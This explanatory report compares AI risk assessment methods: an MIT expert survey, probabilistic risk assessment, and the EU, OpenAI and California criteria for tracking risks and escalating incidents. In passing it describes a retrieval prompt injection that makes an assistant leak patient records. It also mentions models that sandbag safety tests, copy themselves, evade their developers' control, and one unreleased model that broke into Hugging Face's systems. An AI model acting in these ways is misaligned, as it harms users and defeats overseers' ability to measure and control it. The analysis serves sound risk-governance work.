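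On its website, MIT concludes that voluntary action by developers will not be enough. This is plausible, but it rests more on economic reasoning than on the survey. The experts rated who should act, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the effectiveness, cost or side effects of mitigations. They also fear that developers and governments could fail together if competition leads companies to press for weaker rules.

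Some experts rejected the majority's view of responsibility. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed the manufacturer more than the attacker, manufacturers would sell only blunt knives. Another thought regulators were no more responsible for AI risks than judges are for crimes. Better data would not settle these disputes, because they concern blame and duty. The single responsibility rating combined an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so two experts could give the same score for different reasons.

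Vulnerability is more a matter of fact, but the experts did not all understand the term the same way. One accepted that attacks on AI systems would hurt users, but argued that only developers and the companies deploying the systems were exposed to them. The panel reached consensus in 81 per cent of the cases where a group's median vulnerability rating was 5, but in only 14 per cent of those where it was 3.

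### How far to trust the percentages

The panel included few people from the companies and governments that hold much of the relevant information. Among those who named their type of employer, nine worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government. About 79 per cent of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America, while three came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. Many panellists also co-wrote the study. Its co-authors include Caputo, Chin, Raman and Trout, who have proposed their own ways of assessing or insuring AI risk, so any findings that support those proposals are not independent confirmation.

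People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. The researchers invited 826 experts through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 of them, about 20 per cent, completed the survey. If those who took part put a risk at 20 per cent on average, and those who did not would have put it at 5 per cent, the average for everyone invited would be 8 per cent, below the 10 per cent level the researchers used to compare risks. Nobody knows what the others would have answered, so the true bias could be much smaller or larger. Experts also chose which risks to rate, and may have specialised in the ones that alarmed them.

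Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because few general forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart. They concede that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. As a check, they report that the panel's averages match estimates from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose test, since estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would count as a match. The forecast they cite also used a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

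A more serious problem is that the experts were estimating different things, as their comments show. At least two treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. Both thought that AI-related crime already cost more than that, one citing cyberattacks and the other financial scams. By their reading, present losses would count as a catastrophe if they continued, even without a disaster. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if AI made society richer overall.

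Some experts were also unsure whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm it adds. One gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so that fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. If the alternative were an expensive blood test that their insurance did not cover, these patients might be no better off without the formula. The survey's instructions did not make clear whether those deaths should count.

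The gap between the two scenarios is uncertain for a similar reason. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid steering the answers. One expert took it to include compulsory tests before release and controls on computing power, and another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. Others imagined only cheap measures. Another expert noticed that the panel's estimates for excessive reliance on AI had shifted by about 5 percentage points, and wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of thinking in round numbers.

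The format of the question may also have raised the estimates. Someone who knew nothing about a risk and spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20 per cent, close to the panel's averages for its most alarming risks. If the catastrophic level had been split in two, the same person would have given catastrophes a third of the points. The panel did not answer evenly for every risk, but the averages don't show how much the number of levels affected each figure.

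An average can also conceal sharp disagreement. If 80 of 100 experts thought a catastrophe 5 per cent likely and the other 20 thought it 87.5 per cent likely, the average would be 21.5 per cent, which none of them believed. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The confidence intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not show how much the experts disagreed or how far their beliefs might be from the truth.

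For some risks, one expert's answer could change the result. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and they put the chance of catastrophe with mitigations at 12 per cent on average. If one expert who answered 70 per cent had answered zero, the average would have fallen to about 10 per cent, the level at which the researchers single out a risk.

Nor can anyone add the 24 figures together. The five in the table sum to 89.9 per cent, but the chance that at least one of those catastrophes happens could be far lower. If the five were independent, it would be

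1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.834 × 0.820 × 0.872) ≈ 63 per cent

If the outcomes always happened together, the probability of at least one could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated but did not ask for a joint probability.

Some of the risks cause others. One expert gave "governance failure" a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because weak rules lead to racing and unsafe releases. If a company skipped safety tests to beat a competitor, and terrorists then used its model to make a pathogen, the same deaths could count under governance failure, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

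Researchers will be able to compare the estimates with events in late 2030, but they may learn little. Suppose one expert gave a catastrophe a 21.5 per cent chance and another gave it 5 per cent. If it does not happen, the first expert will have given that outcome a 78.5 per cent chance and the second 95 per cent, which favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2. Researchers would need many separate forecasts to tell which expert was better calibrated, and 24 overlapping risks do not provide enough.

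The study's harm scale also had no category for AI systems, so the experts struggled to rate "AI welfare", the possibility that AI systems could suffer. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts and warn readers not to treat its low rating as a judgement that it is unimportant. They also stress that the figures describe expert opinion at one moment, autumn 2025, in a fast-changing field.

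### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The survey covers AI in general, so a company cannot use it to decide whether a particular model is safe. Engineers at nuclear plants answer that kind of question with probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of failures that could end in an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and combine the failure rates of the parts involved. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI, with a spreadsheet that guides assessors through each step.

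The nuclear method needs major changes before it can be used for AI. Engineers can list a power station's pumps and valves and look up how often they fail, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. A model might also get around a safeguard in a way the designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for broad ranges of likelihood instead of exact probabilities. They also cover many dangers roughly rather than a few in depth, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question".

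Assessors first record the model's version, their level of access to it, its safeguards and the period the estimates cover, such as one year or five. They also choose how thorough to be, from a quick scan of broad topics to a detailed study that includes interactions.

They then work through a list with four main headings: the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances, and the parts of society or nature that it could harm. The first three headings describe the hazard, while the last brings in exposure and vulnerability. Under each item, assessors look for hazards in several ways:

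- **Bottlenecks.** They imagine one feature at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For instance, how much better at planning would the model have to be to run an attack on a hospital by itself?
- **Competence and incompetence.** A model can do harm by succeeding, as when it finds a flaw for an attacker, or by failing, as when it miscalculates a drug dose. It can also combine the two, by skilfully carrying out a plan whose consequences it has misunderstood.
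- **Interactions.** Knowledge of software flaws may be fairly harmless in a model without internet access, and so may internet access in a model without that knowledge. A model with both is more dangerous.

Next, the assessors trace a pathway from the model to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant answers questions by consulting a collection of documents, and an attacker adds a document with hidden instructions. When the assistant retrieves that document, it follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. In a hospital, the data could be patients' records.

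Assessors can work forwards from a capability or backwards from a harm. Working backwards from "the hospital's records leak", they might find that an employee could cause the leak by pasting records into a public chatbot. A list of ways in which harm spreads, such as small errors that accumulate or similar models that share a flaw, helps them trace the harm beyond the first victim.

### From a pathway to a report card

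Assessors assign each scenario a severity level. The levels cover deaths, money, unemployment, environmental damage and social disruption, with familiar events as guides.

| Level | Name | Deaths | An example of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | At least 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | At least 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | At least 700 | The attacks of September 11, 2001 |
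| 4 | Devastating | At least 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | At least 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | At least 500 million | A pandemic of Ebola with a long incubation period |

They also place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands. The top band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and each band down to the eighth is ten times less likely than the one above it. The eighth band ends at 1 in 100 million and the ninth begins at 1 in a trillion, so no band covers a one-in-a-billion chance, which is the US aviation limit for certain failures per flight-hour.

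To choose a band, assessors estimate each step of the pathway separately. In a simple case of misuse,

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Suppose an assessor puts the probabilities of the three steps in an attack that would kill 1,000 hospital patients at 40, 10 and 10 per cent. The product is 0.4 per cent, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The assessor can support the estimate for a step with evidence from other tests. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that figure would inform the estimate of an attacker's chance of doing the same. The assessor also records the assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong.

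A table then converts the severity level and likelihood band into a risk level from 0 to 9. The attack on the hospital patients gets a 5. Because the table assigns each combination its own risk level, it avoids the problem of multiplying scores, but its bands are wide. For example, a 1-in-80 chance and a 9-in-10 chance of killing 500 million people both get a 9.

These bands suit rare events better than the chances the survey's panel gave. Under business as usual, 18 of the panel's 24 risks would fall in the top likelihood band and the other six in the next band down, so almost all the differences in likelihood between them would disappear. A 21 per cent chance of just over a million deaths would get a risk level of 8.

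The spreadsheet produces a report card showing the highest risk level for each group of features and the highest overall. It also relates the results to six kinds of large-scale breakdown, such as the failure of infrastructure, government or public health. A separate grid counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning behind them.

Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among the scenarios, so one grave scenario isn't hidden in an average of mild ones. But a team that searches more thoroughly will tend to find a worse scenario. If one company examines 20 scenarios and another examines 200, the more thorough company may report the higher risk level even if its model is safer. Regulators who compared only these levels would give companies a reason to search less thoroughly.

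### Do different assessors agree?

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that a team make the assessment. Members first estimate separately, and if their estimates differ widely, they compare assumptions and may revise their numbers, as in a Delphi study. They need not reach full agreement. The team then keeps the highest estimate that still seems well justified, whereas Saeri and colleagues averaged their panel's answers. If four assessors put a scenario at 1 in 5,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 50, the average is about 1 in 240, but the report card would use 1 in 50. Keeping the highest estimate makes the team less likely to overlook a lone expert who is right, but it also lets a lone expert who is wrong determine the result.

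Even modest disagreement can change a risk level. If a second assessor thought each step of the hospital attack twice as likely, the three estimates would be 80, 20 and 20 per cent. Their product would be 3.2 per cent, eight times the first result, which would raise the risk level from 5 to 6. Because the bands are wide, some disagreements don't change the level, but a small difference near the edge of a band can change it as much as a large one.

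The paper does not show how often this happens. The spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests when Wisakanto and colleagues published the paper. Risk assessment specialists who had reviewed the method especially liked how it breaks down scenarios, records uncertainty and traces harm in both directions. They also wanted exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgement before starting. The researchers planned to publish case studies, but reported no completed assessment of a named AI model and no trial in which separate teams assessed the same model.

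The developers write that the resulting risk levels may not be fully reproducible and that estimates for rare or unprecedented events are hard to validate. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, adds that subjective probabilities could make assessments inconsistent, that ready-made examples might narrow assessors' thinking, and that new AI capabilities could quickly make an assessment obsolete. The same page compares current methods and finds that probabilistic risk assessment has the most balanced performance, but the people promoting that method made the comparison.

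A useful trial would have two teams assess the same model separately, using the same test results. Researchers should then compare the teams' scenarios as well as their report cards, because a card shows only the highest level. Both teams might give the model an 8, one because of a pathogen and the other because of an attack on the electricity grid, without agreeing on any pathway.

Two teams could also agree and both be wrong. To test accuracy, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with observable indicators, or applying the method to past events. For example, assessors could predict how many hospitals will report attacks involving AI next year, and learn from their errors within months. A good record would be a reason to trust their estimates of common steps in a pathway, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of a pandemic that has never happened.

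## How criteria decide which risks are tracked

A thorough assessment takes a lot of work, so a company or regulator must first decide which risks deserve one. It can name the risks in advance or use selection criteria, which are tests that a risk must pass before anyone tracks it. A company may never test its models for a danger that fails its criteria. The EU, OpenAI and California all combine criteria with named risks, but in different ways and with different results.

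### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a risk must meet three conditions to count as systemic. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model to the businesses that build products on it and their customers.

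Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice apply this definition through the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter turns the Act's list of harms into five types of risk and restates the three conditions as "essential characteristics". The five types are very broad, and developers must draw on examples that include major accidents, mental health, privacy, non-human welfare and the concentration of power.

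The chapter also describes six "contributing characteristics".

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The risk grows as models become more capable | A better model finds more flaws in hospital software |
| Reach | The risk grows as more people use the model | A biased chatbot influences more voters |
| Velocity | Harm may arrive faster than people can respond | Malware spreads through a network overnight |
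| Cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | A power cut disables phone networks |
| Irreversibility | The change is permanent, or very hard to undo | A new pathogen becomes established worldwide |
| Asymmetry | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Five terrorists start a pandemic |

The code does not weight these characteristics or require a minimum number of them, so two developers could agree that a risk has three of the six and still disagree about whether it is systemic.

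Developers also consider what could give rise to each risk. For this the code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other sources. It then names four "specified" systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

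### Risks outside the four

A developer that signs the code must treat the four specified risks as systemic, regardless of its own view. To identify any others, it lists the risks its model could pose under the five types, examines their characteristics and sources, and decides which are systemic. It must consider past incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models.

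Suppose a developer is considering whether users might become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. Mental health is among the code's examples, and the chatbot has millions of users. But less advanced chatbots can also foster dependence, so the developer might argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If the developer leaves the risk out for that reason, the code's duties to analyse and reduce systemic risks do not apply to that risk.

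If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it takes on nearly the same duties as for the four specified risks. It must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin of safety. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and assess it again, and if necessary withhold or withdraw the model.

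To decide whether each specified risk is acceptable, the developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers would not be suitable. The code accepts estimates of probability and severity as either numbers or labels such as "moderate".

The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities could exclude many risks, and its effect changes as the best models improve. An ability that was once exceptional becomes ordinary, although it may be as dangerous as before. The independent experts who chaired the drafting wanted the duties to apply only to the most advanced models, and assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed 10²⁵ computing operations in training, the threshold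 above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI uses criteria to choose a short list of "Tracked Categories". It measures these capabilities before deploying a new model that might reach one of its thresholds. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
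- Measurable: testers can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: in a plausible scenario, the harm passes OpenAI's threshold, for example by killing thousands of people.
- Net new: without advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

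A familiar kind of harm can still be net new. Criminals attacked hospitals before 2021, but an attack that once needed a skilled team would count as net new if AI let a novice carry it out. Because the comparison is always with 2021, a danger remains net new as models improve, but under the EU definition it could stop being specific to the most advanced models.

A rule that requires all five tests can easily exclude a real danger. Suppose a capability meets every test, but assessors have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing it on each one. The chance that it passes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If four passes were enough, the chance would rise to about 92 per cent, but OpenAI would also track more risks that do not warrant it.

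Three capabilities passed in 2025: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI puts other worrying capabilities in a second tier, called "Research Categories". These could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five tests, so OpenAI studies them and tries to develop ways of measuring them. There were five:

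- carrying out long tasks without human direction
- deliberately underperforming in safety tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources
- undermining safeguards
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats.

The second tier has no High or Critical thresholds, but it can still affect safeguards. For example, if a model can work for long periods without direction and has reached a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on the safeguards against the model itself causing harm.

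OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. But the company was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

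### California's harm threshold and pathways

California's SB 53 does not ask whether a risk is new, sudden or measurable. It joins a harm threshold to a list of pathways, and a risk is "catastrophic" only if it meets both conditions. The model must materially contribute to a single incident above the law's threshold (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage) by doing one of three things:

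- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose criminals use a model in an attack on hospitals that kills 60 patients. If they give the model a target and leave it to work alone, the attack fits the second pathway. If they direct and approve each step, it probably does not, even though the number of deaths is the same. The EU's description of cyber risk covers both cases because it includes giving attackers abilities they would otherwise lack.

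The pathways make the law more predictable, since a developer does not have to imagine every way AI might contribute to 50 deaths. But an incident far above the harm threshold can fall outside the law if nobody foresaw its pathway.

### Mass persuasion under the EU and OpenAI tests

Suppose a political party uses an AI model to hold private conversations with 20 million voters in the week before an election. If one in 100 switches from the leading candidate to the party's own, 200,000 votes change sides, enough to overturn a lead of almost 400,000.

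The EU code covers this campaign if it manipulates voters, because harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks. The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, with particular emphasis on long exchanges in which people do not realise that anyone is influencing them. The campaign also has most of the contributing characteristics. For example, a small team can reach millions of people within days, and the winner may hold office for years. Because the code names manipulation, a developer cannot leave it out by arguing that less advanced models are persuasive enough and that the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities.

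The campaign does much worse on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has not published a result for each test, so the results below are one reasonable reading.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Uncertain | The route to a changed election is clear, but thousands of deaths would require further steps, such as a civil war |
| Measurable | Partly | An experiment can measure changes of opinion, but not the resulting damage to a democracy |
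| Severe | Probably fails | A manipulated election counts only through the deaths, injuries or economic damage that follow |
| Net new | Probably passes | Propaganda is old, but a party could not have afforded 20 million personal conversations in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Uncertain | The result takes effect quickly, but a court might order a new election |

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of the framework but removed it in 2025, writing that the framework was for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but the reference to severe harm suggests that severity was the main obstacle. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards that show where a piece of content came from. Fortune (2025) reported that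 the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models after release.

The EU and OpenAI disagree mainly about which harms count. The EU protects fundamental rights and democratic processes directly, while OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and economic damage. They also disagree about when to act. The EU expects developers to assess manipulation before release, but OpenAI relies mostly on catching misuse afterwards.

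In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. The first version of the framework rated persuasion as Critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with milder forms of persuasion, but argues that it could not cope with an ability like that, and that a company should track such dangers long before they become serious. OpenAI still studies how persuasive its models are, but without a threshold, no result obliges it to add safeguards.

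Manipulation returned to OpenAI's rules in May 2026 because of the EU code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the code and with SB 53, and it covers the four risks the code specifies. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI now uses two harm thresholds, a lower one based on SB 53 for its legal duties and a much higher one for the Preparedness Framework.

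In the new document, OpenAI defines tiers for three of the specified risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three, but is still developing a method for manipulation. The EU code requires both tiers and estimates for every specified risk. The published document is only a summary, so the AI Office may have received more detail. OpenAI addressed manipulation because the code names it, even though the company had no method for measuring it.

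The Californian law leaves the imaginary campaign out altogether, since persuading voters is not one of its pathways.

### What a "measurable" test leaves out

Requiring measurability makes sense because a company that cannot tell when a model has reached a threshold cannot use the threshold to decide when to add safeguards. But whether a test exists depends on the state of research, not on the size of the danger. Suppose one capability has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 5,000 deaths, and testers can measure it well. Another has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing the same number of deaths, but nobody has found a good test for it. Only the first can be tracked, although the second would be expected to cause ten times as many deaths.

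Secrecy can also make a risk hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the second tier in 2025, partly because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and the company could not fully study the danger without access to it. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Unlike secrecy, which only adds uncertainty, these barriers are a reason to think the risk is smaller.

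Sandbagging causes a different problem, because a model that hides its hacking ability may appear to be below the cybersecurity threshold when it is above it. OpenAI suggests either finding a test that overcomes the deception or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. In its 2026 document, OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The same rule could help with risks that lack good tests, but a company that applied it to everything it could not measure would have to restrict almost every new model.

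### How much discretion remains

Criteria such as "plausible" and "irremediable" require judgement. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, although faster research does not directly cause deaths, because new capabilities could appear faster than the company can control them and one might then cause severe harm. Persuasion also causes deaths only indirectly, but OpenAI does not track it. OpenAI can defend the distinction, because it considers self-improvement potentially irremediable and has measures of how much a model speeds up research. Still, an assessor who accepted a long chain of causes in both cases, or in neither, might have chosen different categories.

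OpenAI writes the tests, applies them and can change them. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It promises to announce the change, to remain more protective than the other developer, and to lower the safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which OpenAI itself would judge.

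The EU code gives developers less freedom. They cannot drop any of its four specified risks for failing a test of their own. They make the first decision about other risks, but they must interpret the criteria in good faith and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. In California, the legislature chose both the harm threshold and the pathways, so developers mainly judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material.

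### Which incidents reach the authorities

Criteria also determine which AI incidents officials hear about after something has gone wrong. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tried them on ten documented incidents. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

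1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Did it cause a recognised type of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
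6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Depending on the answers, the assessor escalates the incident, alerts other countries to it or discards it. Of the ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Gomez and colleagues escalated a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

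The criteria were chosen from 27 candidates. Irreversibility became its own criterion, speed became part of the question about spread across borders, and newness did not become a separate criterion. OpenAI, by contrast, requires every tracked risk to be net new. The difference makes sense because a company wants to know what its model adds to existing dangers, while officials facing an emergency need to know how far the harm will spread.

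According to Gomez and colleagues, rules miss serious cases because a trigger works only if somebody holds data that reveals the incident and the rules define both what counts as an incident and how to grade its harm. Without both the data and the definitions, a better trigger will not help. Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in current rules.

Some rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even though officials need to act earlier. A developer may discover that thieves have copied a model's weights but have no way of knowing how the thieves use them. Under SB 53, the theft generally becomes reportable only once it has led to harm such as injury. By contrast, a country must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. But the code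 uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

Assessing incidents one at a time can hide their total harm. In one case, people used xAI's Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but Gomez and colleagues judge the total to be severe. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that have the same root cause when assessing them.

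Legal thresholds may also be impractical. The AI Act requires a developer to determine whether someone has infringed a fundamental right, which it cannot easily tell from its own data. SB 53's numbers are much clearer, but they exclude a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people without killing or seriously injuring more than 50. The financial rules use several lower limits, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure that lasts more than 24 hours.

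Finally, some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind crosses borders constantly and doesn't start with a single event. A rule that covered any such harm would therefore be triggered permanently, but if the rule required a distinct event, this harm would never trigger it.

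Ten incidents are too few to show how often these weaknesses matter. Gomez and colleagues also designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they tested only their own criteria in full, not the EU and Californian rules. They report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, yet both passed the severity test once the assessors had grouped similar cases. This is hard to reconcile with their method, and another team using the same scale might have discarded both.

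One proposal is for regulators to track continuing harms by watching for unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. A chatbot company with 700 million weekly users might normally find signs of serious mental illness in 0.07 per cent of them, or 490,000 people. If the regulator set a limit of 0.09 per cent, the company would have to report when the number passed 630,000. This would catch a new model that made matters worse, but it would treat the usual 490,000 cases as normal. The regulator would also need comparable figures from several companies, which use different definitions and publish their findings only occasionally.

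## Fixed lists of risk categories compared with assessment by parts

A fixed list names risk categories that an assessor must check regardless of how large each risk currently is, so a developer cannot skip cyberattacks because its own estimate of the danger is low. How well this works depends on who wrote the list, what they left out and what the assessor has to do for each category.

### How people compile lists

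The most comprehensive list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for documents that classify AI risks, found 17,288 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43 (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). Suggestions from experts later brought the total to 74. The researchers copied every named risk out of these documents, which gave them 1,725 entries by March 2026, up from just over 1,600 entries from 65 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Many of the documents name the same risks, so there are fewer separate risks than entries.

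Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by starting with an existing classification and changing its categories where entries did not fit. They ended up with seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated these 24 risks. About 13 per cent of the entries did not fit any category, mostly because the original documents gave too little detail.

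Slattery and colleagues also sorted the entries by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it happens before or after deployment. They attributed the harm to AI systems in 42 per cent of the entries and to people in 38 per cent, and placed it after deployment in 62 per cent. These percentages measure how often authors write about each kind of risk, not how often the harm occurs.

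The US standards agency NIST has a much shorter list. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes a supplement that lists 12 risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. NIST names some of them after an outcome ("environmental impacts"), some after the thing affected, and some after a source ("value chain and component integration", which covers faulty parts and data from suppliers). In a footnote, NIST suggests regrouping the 12 under technical faults, human misuse and effects on society, and puts data privacy in all three groups.

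Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use similar groups. Their report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides eight risks into three kinds:

- malicious use: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks: effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

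Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" to describe risks that come from widespread use of AI across society. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid is a systemic risk under the EU's definition, but counts as malicious use in the international report.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts risks into five areas by their main impact. The areas are crime and misuse, the integrity of information, critical systems, slow changes to society, and catastrophe.

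One accident can show how much the classifications differ. Suppose an AI system outputs a made-up drug dose, and a nurse who has come to trust the system gives that dose to a patient.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Where the accident could go |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, domains | Type of hazard or harm | Lack of robustness, false information or overreliance |
| MIT, causes | Who acted, with what intent and when | AI system or a mixture, unintentional, after deployment |
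| NIST | Outcome, thing affected or source | Confabulation (invented content) or human-AI configuration |
| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm arises | Reliability challenges, under malfunctions |
| World Internet Conference | Main impact | Critical system risks |

Although none of these answers is wrong, a regulator who added up reports from developers using different lists would be counting different things.

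### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin (2025) proposes describing each risk along several dimensions instead of by category alone. The paper applies seven dimensions to six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

The two kinds of loss of control show why this might help. A list would probably put them under one heading, but Chin rates them the same on only one dimension. "Variable" means that the answer depends on the scenario or matters little.

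| Dimension | Question | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding or by failing? | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause it? | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | Single agent | Multi-agent |
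| Linearity | Is the path direct, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of another effect? | First-order | Variable |

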